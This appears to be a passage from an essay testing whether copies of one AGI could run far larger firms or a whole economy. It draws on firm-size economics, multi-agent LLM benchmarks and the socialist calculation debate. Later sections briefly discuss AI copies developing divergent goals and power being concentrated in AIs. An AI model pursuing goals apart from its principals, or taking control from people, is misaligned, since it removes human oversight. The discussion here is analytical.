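In the discussion under Dai's post, Shah questioned this step, drawing on his experience at large companies. His difficulty was that the company's plan, to the extent that it had one, was too large and complex to understand easily, not that he disagreed with his employers' goals. He thought well-meaning agents might even work most efficiently without everyone understanding the full plan, because explaining it to them all could take a great deal of time. Spending two hours explaining a change of plan to each of 20,000 willing employees, for example, would take 40,000 hours, or about twenty years of one person's work.

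Dai suggested calling these "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences", roughly what economists call information costs. His answer to them was Hanson's model of nearly independent divisions. He also pointed Shah to *Firm Inefficiency*, a blog post in which Hanson lists 22 ways firms seem to waste money. Shah replied that he was now more convinced that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the others.

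Many of Hanson's examples look like conflicts of aims. Bosses punish people who bring bad news, firms keep employees who everyone knows contribute too little, and hardly anyone records whose predictions in meetings came true. His working hypothesis is that the people closest to each inefficiency gain from it, and that internal coalitions face stronger pressure to survive than firms do.

But Hanson's list is weak evidence about which kind of cost is larger. He doesn't estimate what any of these inefficiencies cost, and he grants that no single example is overwhelmingly obvious. Some could have causes other than conflicting aims. A firm may hold too many meetings because its staff have a lot to tell one another, and a division may keep data to itself because nobody has had time to put it in a form others can use. A list of inefficiencies is also likely to leave out the cost Shah described.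 If explaining the plan to 20,000 people costs more than it is worth, leaving them confused isn't inefficient, but it still makes a large firm more expensive to run.

### Hanson's puzzle about divisions

Dai borrowed the model from Hanson's blog post *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, which compares a dozen separate public firms with a dozen divisions of one large firm. As far as possible, the divisions keep the same accounts as the separate firms and pay their managers in the same way. Investors can also buy tracking stocks, which are shares whose value follows a single division.

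Since the chief executive can still step in where coordination helps, the large firm should do at least as well as the twelve small ones. The economist Arnold Kling also asked at Econlib (2009) why a small firm would ever have an advantage if the head of a large one can choose to decentralise. Yet Hanson thought profitability data showed that the largest firms were usually too big.

Hanson divided the possible explanations into "can't" and "won't". Perhaps divisions can't reproduce the accounts, investor scrutiny or incentives of independent firms. Or perhaps they could, but chief executives won't let them. He found the second more plausible. A chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and arguably should earn less than the people running them, so anyone in the job has a reason to interfere. Kling had suggested to him that chief executives also overrate their own decisions,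 and that a large decentralised firm, such as the insurer AIG, can't control the risks each unit takes.

If "won't" is the right answer, conflicting aims explain the puzzle, which supports Dai. But the conflict is between the chief executive and the owners, and the AGIs in Dai's imagined company serve the chief executive. If she wants to interfere with a division that is doing well, they will help her do it. They might warn her that it is a mistake, and if she owned the company she would at least bear the cost herself. But copying an AI throughout the workforce doesn't by itself prevent such interference.

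If large organizations work less well because of inability rather than conflicting aims, some costs of size would remain even if everyone were perfectly loyal. One such cost may be the loss of competition between divisions, which Shah raises.

### What a team loses when everyone agrees

Hanson wrote in *Shulman On Superorgs* that perfectly matched values are consistent with poor coordination, but he didn't list the other factors that matter. Economists had already studied some of them in team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*. They define a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but observe different things and make separate decisions. Team theorists look for the best rule for turning each member's observations into actions, and calculate how much communication between members is worth.

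Suppose two branches of a firm share one spare van. On any day, the van is worth either $1,000 or $200 to each branch, with equal probability, and each manager knows only her own branch's need. If the managers don't communicate, the van might as well always go to the same branch, where it is worth $600 a day on average. If they do, it goes to the branch that needs it more. At least one branch has the higher need three days out of four, so the average rises to $800, which makes communication worth $200 a day. If communicating takes $250 of the managers' time each day, the firm is better off without it, even though both managers are honest.

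If communication is instead free but each manager cares only about her own branch, both will always claim the higher need, so their reports are useless and the van is again worth $600. An outsider who saw only where the van went could not tell which firm had conflicting aims and which had communication costs. The same difficulty affects most attempts to measure the two costs in real firms.

Shared aims may not be enough for two parties to coordinate, even when both know the same rule. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* considers two players who get nothing unless they make the same choice. If both choose X, each gets 1, and if both choose Y, each gets an amount that varies. They should choose Y whenever that amount is more than 1. But if their estimates of the amount differ slightly, they will sometimes choose differently. When the true amount is exactly 1 and each estimate is independently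 equally likely to be too high or too low, they will fail half the time. Two copies of an AI could prevent this by letting one decide for both, but that copy would have to send the other a message after they have made their estimates.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, goes further in *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios, so an army officer had to reach the marines by calling through Fort Bragg, North Carolina, from a pay phone. A more ordinary example is a car dealership whose marketing staff advertise particular cars while the sales staff don't know which ones. Wentworth attributes such failures to difficulty finding the right person, or to the lack of a channel or common language. He thinks that putting the right two or three people in a room for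 a day would solve the large majority of them.

A commenter objected that "usually" had little support and that mistrust and differing goals often cause the information problems. The Grenada example could fit either view, since armed services that compete for budgets may have little interest in buying compatible radios. Wentworth chose his examples as selectively as Hanson did, so his examples don't show which cost is larger either.

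They do show that Dai could be right that firms would grow while being wrong about the cause, because AI could plausibly make it much cheaper to convert data between formats and work out who needs to know something.

### Orders and reports that pass through layers

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) set out the model of management layers that *The Headless Firm* discusses. Williamson argued that loss of control could limit a firm's size even without any conflict of aims. Each layer distorts both the reports going up and the instructions going down. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Top managers also have limited attention, so they know less about each part of the firm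 as it expands. Williamson wrote that the loss of control "will exist even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", and that conflicting objectives make it worse.

In the model, α is the share of a manager's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and *s* is the number of people each manager supervises. Adding a layer multiplies the wage bill by *s* but output by only α*s*. If α is below 1, the wage bill eventually catches up with the value of output.

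Suppose each manager supervises ten people. A production worker who carried out top management's intentions perfectly would add $200,000 a year in value, and wages come to $100,000 per production worker, including a share of the managers' pay. If α is 0.8, profit is highest with two steps between the top and the production workers, and 100 production workers. If α is 0.9, it is highest with six steps and a million production workers. If α is 0.99, even a firm with 100 million production workers would carry out 92% of top management's intentions, so the model would imply no practical limit on the firm's size.

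Both kinds of cost lower α. Suppose misunderstanding loses 10% at each step, and self-interest loses 11% of what remains, which gives an α of 0.8. Removing the self-interest, which causes about half of the loss, would raise α to 0.9 and the best size from 100 workers to a million. So conflicting aims don't have to be most of the problem for their removal to increase size greatly. The figures are extreme because the example assumes that a firm of a million loses no more at each step than a firm of a hundred. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck's 2002 doctoral thesis, found no company in American business with more than a million employees or more than ten layers.

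van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated a boss and a worker with no conflict of aims at all. The worker is honest and obedient, the boss is extremely intelligent, and each message between them contains some error. A boss with slightly wrong information asks for the wrong things, which makes her next information worse. In eight of ten runs, each lasting 100 decision periods, her control suddenly collapsed. It collapsed in the other two when the simulation ran for longer.

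They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but the simulation gives this result only with an added assumption, that messages become disproportionately more distorted as they depart from reality. In an earlier version without this assumption, control varied but never collapsed. The assumption comes from experiments on human memory and may not apply to AI, because one copy of an AI can forward a document to another unchanged. A copy that had to summarise a million-page document might still leave out something that mattered.

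The theory also doesn't settle whether conflicting aims must limit size. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the number of layers doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who report this result, reject it because they think it needs implausible assumptions. If it holds, good monitoring could already stop agency costs from limiting firms' size, and AGI workers would add less than Dai expects.

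### Sharing out knowledge

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explains why a hierarchy would exist even if everyone shared one goal. Teaching every worker to solve every problem is expensive, so production workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the rarest further up. The best arrangement depends on the cost of acquiring knowledge and on how much time a specialist spends on each question.

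Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 80% of them, and each question takes a tenth of a specialist's day. One specialist can then support 50 workers. There are two ways that AI could raise this to 500:

- If it cut the time per question to a hundredth of a day, the specialist would answer 100 questions daily, and workers would depend on her as much as before.
- If it enabled workers to solve 98% of problems themselves, she would answer ten questions daily, and they would depend on her much less.

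Cheaper information can allow a firm to grow larger with either more or less central control. Copies of one AGI would start with the same general knowledge, so they would have little need for a hierarchy based on differences in that knowledge. They would still have to share facts that only some of them had observed.

### How much larger the best size would be

A simple illustration shows how the split between the two costs affects firm size. Let *n* be the number of workers and count one worker's yearly output as one unit. The cost per unit is

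*F*/*n* + *kn*

where *F* is a fixed cost and *k* is the amount by which each extra worker raises the coordination cost per unit. The cost is lowest where its derivative, −*F*/*n*² + *k*, is zero, so the best size is *n* = √(*F*/*k*).

With *F* at $100 million and *k* at $1, the best size is 10,000 workers and each unit costs $20,000. Cutting *k* by 99% raises the best size to 100,000 workers and lowers the cost per unit to $2,000.

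If conflicting aims make up a share *a* of *k*, removing them multiplies the best size by 1/√(1 − *a*). The firm becomes about 1.4 times as large if *a* is 50%, and about 3.2 times as large, with some 32,000 workers, if *a* is 90%. Even if Dai is right that conflicting aims cause most of the cost, the firm in this version of the model remains far smaller than a whole economy.

The increase is greater if coordination costs rise more slowly with size. If the second term is *kn*^*p*, removing the conflicts multiplies the best size by (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1+*p*)). The first two rows of the table use *p* = 1 and *p* = 0.5. The third uses *k* ln *n*, which roughly describes a hierarchy that adds one layer, at the same cost each time, whenever the firm grows tenfold.

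| Coordination cost per unit when the firm grows tenfold | Conflicts are 50% of *k* | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 1.4 times larger | 3.2 | 10 |
| Rises about threefold | 1.6 | 4.6 | 22 |
| Rises by a fixed amount | 2 | 10 | 100 |

All these figures depend on the assumption that the costs of conflicting aims and of information grow at the same rate. If they don't, which cost rises with size matters more than which is larger. Suppose that at 10,000 workers conflicting aims cost $10,000 per unit and information costs $40,000, but only the cost of the conflicts rises as the firm grows. Removing the conflicts would then remove the limit on size, even though they were only a fifth of the coordination cost. If only the information cost rises, removing the conflicts makes the firm cheaper to run but doesn't change its best size.

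Hanson's divisions are important to Dai's argument because they could let a firm grow without raising its information cost per unit, however high that cost is to begin with. This requires that the added divisions need no more communication than separate companies do. In Shah's example of the large plan, by contrast, each new part makes the whole harder for everyone to understand.

### Studies of real firms

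To estimate how much larger loyal AI workers would make firms, economists would need to know how each cost changes as a firm grows. The closest studies measure one of these costs indirectly, usually in a setting where the other could also explain the result.

In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen asked almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia how far plant managers could decide on investment, hiring, production and sales without head office. Firms based in regions where people trust each other more gave plant managers more freedom. Multinationals also gave more freedom to subsidiaries in countries that people in the home country tended to trust. This suggests that fear of conflicting aims keeps decisions at head office. But people who trust each other may also communicate more easily, which could explain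 some of the effect.

The same three economists and Garicano (2014) later studied technology in American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more freedom where software gave them better access to information, and less where internal networks made communication easier. Garicano's theory predicts this pattern even if everyone in the firm has the same aims. But an internal network also lets head office monitor managers more closely, so agency costs could partly explain the second result.

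Franchising allows a more direct comparison, because the same restaurant can be run by an owner who keeps the profit or by a manager on a salary. In 1967, John Shelton published data from a chain whose restaurants had switched between the two. Sales were similar, but profit margins averaged about 9.5% under franchise owners and 1.8% under company managers. Since the location, menu and brand stayed the same, a large part of the difference probably arose because owners controlled costs more carefully when the money was their own. This is good evidence that conflicting aims can be expensive in a single restaurant, but it comes from one chain and doesn't show whether the loss per restaurant rises as a chain grows.

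In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson studied American firms that own successive stages of production. About half of the plants at the earlier stage reported no shipments to their own firm's later stages. A sawmill, for example, might send no wood to a furniture factory with the same owner. The economists suggest that firms own such plants mainly to share things like management skill, and they found that plants became more like the rest of the firm after a takeover. Many large firms thus already contain units that exchange few or no goods, somewhat as in Hanson's model. But units have to coordinate more than goods, and shipment records don't show how much time managers spend keeping the units' plans consistent.

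## How well copies of an AI coordinate in practice

Economists can't give everyone in a real firm the same aims and measure the coordination costs that remain. Developers can come closer to that experiment with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They can have several copies of one model work for the same user and compare the group with a single copy. Researchers have made many such comparisons since 2025 and found that copies working for the same user still have high coordination costs, which depend on the task and how it is divided.

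### What copies share

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any input. They therefore start with the same knowledge, skills and dispositions, such as a tendency to check sums twice. They differ in their context, the text each copy is working from, which includes its instructions, what it has read and a record of what it has done. Copies that keep notes from one session to the next also build up different memories.

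A copy's behaviour is a function *f*(*w*, *c*) of its weights *w* and its context *c*. Suppose two copies are improving an accounting program. One is told to make it faster, and stops the program from logging every change. The other is told to help the auditors, and writes a report that depends on the log. The report doesn't work because the log is missing changes, even though either copy would have done the same in the other's place.

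Copies with the same weights may not have the same aims either. Training may dispose a model to do what its user asks, which is why the van buyer's copy and the seller's copy had opposite goals. Dai's argument avoids this case because all his copies serve the chief executive. But training may instead dispose a model to finish whatever task it receives. Copies with different tasks would then have different aims even when they worked for the same person. The copy working on speed would have no reason to keep the log, even if it knew about the auditors.

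In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo suggests that members of a group of AGIs might have divergent goals even if they start out identical. He expects them to need structures and norms for working together, such as rules for debating disagreements. A group could change its norms more easily than a single AGI could rearrange its own parts. But the single AGI's parts would probably work together more efficiently because they were trained together for one objective. By analogy, Ngo thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two people collaborating.

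Developers could also train the copies as a team, but Ngo points out that it is hard to tell which copy deserves credit for a result. If one copy gets in the others' way while starting to learn a new skill, the group does worse, and the lower reward trains that copy to stop trying.

A commenter on the essay noted that copies can have more or less in common. Exact duplicates with the same memory share the most, followed by copies that split from a common past, copies with the same weights but no shared memories, and copies that further training has changed. A firm could brief one copy on a whole project and then duplicate it a hundred times, whereas it would have to brief a hundred people separately. The copies would still diverge as they worked.

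### Failures in early systems

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which several language models worked together. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, and on popular tests the groups often did little better than a single agent. The published version covers more than 1,600 records of what the agents wrote and did. The researchers closely analyzed 150 records and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results.

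These findings concern old models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and Cemri and colleagues thought that better design could still improve the systems a good deal. Like Hanson's list of inefficiencies in firms, a catalogue of failures doesn't show how much each one reduces performance. To measure that, researchers have to give a single agent the same task and budget.

### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of agents on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some groups, the agents worked independently and a final step combined their answers. In others, a coordinator assigned the work and collected the results, or the agents discussed the task as equals. The table gives average success rates for three of the six sets of tasks.

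| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator | Agents discussing as equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The financial questions are easy to divide, since one agent can read the news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, though, each step depends on the one before. To build a piece of stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked supplies that every agent could already see, and only the third did anything the job required.

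Across all six sets of tasks, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but they did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. A firm does both kinds of work. Reconciling the accounts of 400 branches resembles the financial questions, because the branches can work in parallel, much like Hanson's nearly independent divisions, while designing one engine is more like the wall.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule held in 94% of the combinations of model and task set that they checked on two of the benchmarks. They call it their most robust finding, but the term in their regression that measures whether a strong single agent reduces the benefit of a group is no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six sets of tasks.

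Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect groups to lose. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything that a single agent has in its context, and *M* a message that it writes from *C* for another agent. The message can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't in *C*, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

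where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The best possible guess from *M* can therefore never beat the best possible guess from *C*. An agent that has *C* could always write the message itself and then answer from that.

They tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Single agents answered 41.8% correctly on average, and five kinds of group answered between 33.3% and 38.8%, when each side could use 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, the best kinds of group almost caught up, with 42.3% against 42.6% for single agents. Groups could do better when the context was corrupted enough. For example, a group that worked through the question in steps did better than a single agent after the researchers replaced 70% of one model's context with random tokens.

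The inequality assumes that the single agent already has all the information. In the supermarket example, the news about the regatta starts at one branch, so no agent at head office has it until somebody sends it. The theory gives a reason to expect problems when copies share information, but it doesn't show that a single agent could avoid them in a large firm, or that people would do any better.

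### What the extra agents cost

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 rounds of reasoning per task on average. A group with a coordinator took 27.7, and a group whose workers could also message one another took 44.3. Since the budgets were equal, agents that used more rounds for coordination had less of their budget left for the task.

For a group of *n* agents, the researchers estimate the total number of rounds as

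*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

which gives 69 rounds for six agents and 157 for ten. Doubling a large group multiplies the rounds by about 3.3, which is close to the fourfold increase in possible pairs when a human workforce doubles. But the estimate averages over very different ways of organising the agents. At *n* = 3, independent agents took 11.4 rounds and agents discussing as equals took 26.1. A hierarchy might slow the increase for copies, as it does for people.

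Errors also spread from one agent to the next. Kim and colleagues estimate from records of the agents' work that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the results. These figures measure how much extra work the errors caused. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Checking can prevent much of this. Suppose a job passes through twenty copies in turn, and each has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the result. About 82% of jobs come out right. If another copy checks each step and catches 90% of the mistakes, about 98% come out right, but the firm pays for twenty checks on every job. Copies also tend to miss mistakes they would have made themselves. If they missed half the mistakes for this reason and caught 90% of the rest, the checks would catch only 45% of all mistakes, and about 90%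 of jobs would come out right.

### Several agents on one program

Much of the recent evidence comes from software, where agents can easily break one another's work. *CooperBench* (2026) contains more than 600 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. On average, their success rate was 30% lower than when one agent added both features. *CooperBench* contrasts this with human teams, which usually get more done when someone joins. Output isn't quite the same measure as success rate, because two people can finish more work in a week than one and still make more mistakes in the parts that have to fit together. In rare cases, the agents developed ways to coordinate, such as dividing up roles or resources and negotiating.

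Some of the loss arises because agents don't know what the others are doing. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents that each received one requirement worked without knowing about one another. With open-weight models, they met all the requirements 32% of the time, compared with 96% for a single agent that had the full list, even though both had correct tests. Having the agents take turns, passing the code back and forth, raised the success rate to 52% for one family of models and 70% for another. But it cost nearly twice as much as the single agent and worked no better than handing the code over once. Taking turns also wouldn't work for hundreds of agents.

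When coding agents work in parallel, each agent's part can look correct until someone combines the parts and they break, according to *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026). The paper treats this as a scheduling problem to be solved before work starts, by giving agents parts that don't overlap and setting the order in which to combine them.

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) shows how much the division of work among agents matters. One task was to write a program that passed as many of 375 tests as possible. Agents working one after another passed 59 on average, at a cost of $1.80. When each agent took separate files, they finished in about half the time but passed only 47, at a cost of $2.37. A method that kept closely connected code together passed 75 for $0.87. The models had not changed, so the gain came entirely from dividing the work better. Firms face the same problem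 when they decide which work belongs in which department.

### Results with newer models

By late 2026, teams of agents were beating single agents on some large programming jobs. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working version whose code they can't read. In each team, a lead agent could hand parts of the job to workers. Teams of the strongest model scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

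Most of the benefit of using worker agents came from planning. A lead agent that used workers only to explore the original program, then wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. Having more than four workers write code added little benefit, because they split the code into more files that the lead had to fit together. On another benchmark, where the agents received an outline of the program at the start, workers were most useful for writing code.

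Some of the failures were easy to fix. Leads that kept working while they waited for their workers sometimes finished before all the reports had arrived, which lowered the score by about 6 points. Instructing leads to collect every report before finishing recovered those points. This is a simple example of the norms that Ngo expected copies to need.

Samway and colleagues also found that a mixed team can be more cost-effective than identical copies. When a strong model led workers from a much cheaper model, the team got 47.5% of the benefit of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost, as long as the cheaper workers only helped with planning. When they wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong model alone. A firm might therefore use many different models, even if one developer supplied them all, and lose some of the similarity between workers that Dai's argument relied on.

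Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested later models in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. When an agent could delegate to copies of itself on randomly chosen tasks, the finished programs passed only 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much to produce. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. A smaller test with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave similar results.

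Using a group of agents helped more on hard tasks, but much of the improvement came from extra checking. One hard task was to rebuild a database tool called atlas. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the tests, while a group reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before it started and to check its own version before it finished, it reached 75%. A single agent using the newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without those instructions, and adding helpers raised its score by only 2 percentage points.

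The two studies differ on where teams help most, since Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks. But their single agents used tools only about 20 times per task, while their teams used them between 44 and 140 times. So in both studies, some of the apparent benefit of teamwork may come from doing more work.

Groups kept an advantage in some very long runs. Lyu and colleagues let agents work for up to 20 hours on three hard tasks, and groups eventually overtook single agents at equal cost, except where the group's code broke. One reason seems to be that a long record of past work holds an agent back. Single agents that periodically restarted with an empty record made faster early progress than those that kept theirs. This counts somewhat against Patel's picture of a central AI that absorbs everything its copies learn, at least with current models.

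### Large groups at work

Developers already use groups of agents for jobs that divide easily into parts. Anthropic built one such system for research, and Kim and colleagues cite its report that these systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in the research system's performance. Using more tokens may therefore matter more than how the agents work together. Anthropic also found that most programming tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on at the same time than research does.

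Copies of an AI can still complete large programming projects together. Lyu and colleagues describe a case in which 16 Claude agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could build a working version of the core of the Linux operating system. The small groups in most experiments produced far less, but this case doesn't show whether a single agent with the same budget would have done worse.

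### Whether coordination has to be perfect

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, agrees that AIs will be able to coordinate with one another, but he expects this ability to improve by degrees rather than be almost unlimited from the start. He points out that current AIs can't merge into a single agent. If he is right, control would become concentrated gradually, so people could see this coming, notice the harm before it became extreme, and pull back if it grew too great. Barnett also thinks that when people hand over control of the world to AIs, the AIs will probably be only modestly better than humans at coordinating.

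One reply is that gradual progress can still end with advanced AIs acting like a single agent, and that the failings of current AIs are weak evidence about later ones. Barnett answers that slow progress makes the problem much easier to manage, even if the outcome is the same.

Copies of an AI could make larger firms possible even if they coordinate far from perfectly, as long as they do it more cheaply than people. Gradual progress could also have sudden effects. In the earlier example based on Williamson's model, raising the share of intentions that survives each layer from 90% to 99% removed any practical limit on a firm's size. If real firms behaved like that, a few years of steady improvement might give people much less warning than Barnett expects. His view fits better with the simpler cost model, in which halving coordination costs made the best size for a firm only about 1.4 times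 as large.

The experiments don't show how quickly copies are getting better at working together. *CooperBench* found in January 2026 that teamwork made performance worse, and later studies found that it helped, but they used different tasks and often let the teams spend more. When Lyu and colleagues compared three generations of one model family on the same tasks, the clearest improvement was in what a single agent could do alone. Such progress reduces the need for coordination, because one copy can finish a job that used to need several. A very large firm would still need coordination, because no single copy could read everything that mattered. Dai's argument requires copies to coordinate more cheaply than human employees, which these studies don't test because they compare groups of copies with single copies rather than with groups of people.

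## Whether one AI could plan production as well as markets do

Dai's argument ends with one AGI running a whole economy. Even if its copies coordinated perfectly, they would still have to decide how much steel to make, which factories should get it, and when to try a new way of making it. In a market economy, prices and competition settle much of this. In the 1920s, economists began the socialist calculation debate over whether a central planner could do it as well.

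### Planning without markets

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920). He accepted that a socialist state could let people trade consumer goods and could easily decide whether it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil. But he thought it would fail at choosing how to produce them.

Suppose planners can build a power station with 500 tonnes of steel and 200 of cement, or with 300 of steel and 600 of cement. The first design is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth less than two tonnes of cement. A private firm can check this by looking up the prices. Mises argued that if the state owns all the steel and cement and never sells any, they have no prices, so planners can't tell which design wastes less.

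The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They would start with any set of prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. Managers of state firms would treat these prices as given and produce as cheaply as they could.

Abba Lerner, another socialist economist, simplified the managers' instructions in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (Lerner, 1937). Under his rule, each manager uses more of an input until the last unit adds output worth just what that unit costs, which makes the product's price equal its marginal cost. Lerner preferred this to telling managers to maximise profit, because a manager whose firm dominates its market can raise profit by producing too little.

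In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), Hayek objected that such schemes assume somebody already has all the facts, when knowledge is actually scattered. But he also wrote that even a single mind that controlled a small economy and had all the data would need something like prices. Otherwise it would have to rethink the whole plan whenever anything changed.

### Prices inside one organisation

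One owner can therefore still use prices. Suppose a company has 100 units of electric power to divide between two plants that make the same product. The first plant makes 20√*x* tonnes with *x* units, and the second makes 10√*y* tonnes with *y* units. A little more power adds 10/√*x* tonnes per unit at the first plant and 5/√*y* at the second. Total output is highest when these are equal, which means *x* = 4*y*, so the first plant gets 80 units and the second gets 20. Together they then make about 224 tonnes, compared with 212 if each gets 50 units.

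Head office can find this split without knowing either formula. It announces an internal price for power, in tonnes of output per unit, and each plant asks for power until another unit would add less output than the price.

| Internal price | First plant asks for | Second plant asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 1.25 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| about 1.12 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This is Lange's procedure on a small scale. The plants don't trade power on a market, yet the price of 1.12 measures what another unit is worth at either plant. So Mises was wrong if he meant that useful prices are impossible in principle without private owners.

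The method requires truthful reports. If the second plant's manager earns a bonus on her own output, she may claim that her plant can make 20√*y*. Head office would then give each plant 50 units. Her output would rise from 45 tonnes to 71, and the company's total would fall to 212. Copies of an AGI with shared aims would have no reason to exaggerate, which is an advantage over the managers Lange had in mind.

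The copies at each plant also have to know its production function, the formula that relates power to output. Suppose the second plant could make 20√*y* with a different furnace lining that nobody has tried. The best split would then be 50 units each, and the company would make 283 tonnes. But because nobody has tried the lining, the copies would honestly report 10√*y*, and head office would choose a split that makes 224 tonnes.

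Hayek made a related point against Lange in 1940, according to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. He argued that to check whether managers had chosen the best method, inspectors would have to compare their results with calculations for methods that nobody had used. Shared aims would remove the need to check for cheating, but somebody would still have to work out how well the unused methods would work.

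To run an economy as well as markets do, an AGI would have to compute a plan, collect local knowledge, learn what people want and discover better methods. AI helps with some of these much more than others.

### Computing the plan

Nearly thirty years after his first article, Lange wrote that his task would now be much simpler, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to use the market.

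The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the size of the task in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012). He considered linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. It finds the plan with the most valuable output, given the available resources and fixed recipes for turning them into goods. For *n* quantities to choose and *m* constraints, the best guarantee that Shalizi knew of for the number of steps was proportional to

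(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *ε* is the error that planners will accept. If *m* grows along with *n*, the number of steps grows as *n*^3.5. Accepting a larger error saves little time, because *ε* appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and the time grows by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so a single plan would take roughly a thousand years to compute.

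Faster desktops since 2012 hardly change this figure, because the one-second assumption already included about a decade of progress. If a problem took three minutes in 2012 and speeds have doubled every two years since, it would take about 1.4 seconds in 2026, and the full plan would take 1,400 years. AI developers already use 50,000 chips for training. If each chip were ten times as fast as the desktop, that many could finish the plan in about a day, provided the work divided perfectly among them.

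Using many processors probably wouldn't solve this problem. A follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012), explains that they speed up such a calculation easily only if its constraints have a special structure, which Shalizi saw no reason to expect in an economy. The estimated computing time also rises steeply with the plan's detail. A plan that specified each week of the year separately would have 52 times as many variables and take about a million times as long to compute, so a calculation that had taken one day would take nearly 3,000 years.

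Better algorithms might help more than faster computers. The mathematician Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, because both computers and algorithms had improved. Shalizi's formula gives an upper limit on the computation needed for the hardest problems of a given size. He accepted that real economies might be easier, but saw no good evidence that they were.

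Planners could instead divide the problem and ignore some of the connections between the parts. If each of the thousand locations had its own plan, one desktop computer could calculate all the plans in 23 minutes. But the plans for Smolensk and Moscow might both count on the same wool. Prices for wool and other shared inputs would prevent some of these clashes. Shalizi noted that each processor would then be very much like a firm, and that the state could still own them all. An AGI that ran an economy might therefore organise much of it as a kind of market among its own copies.

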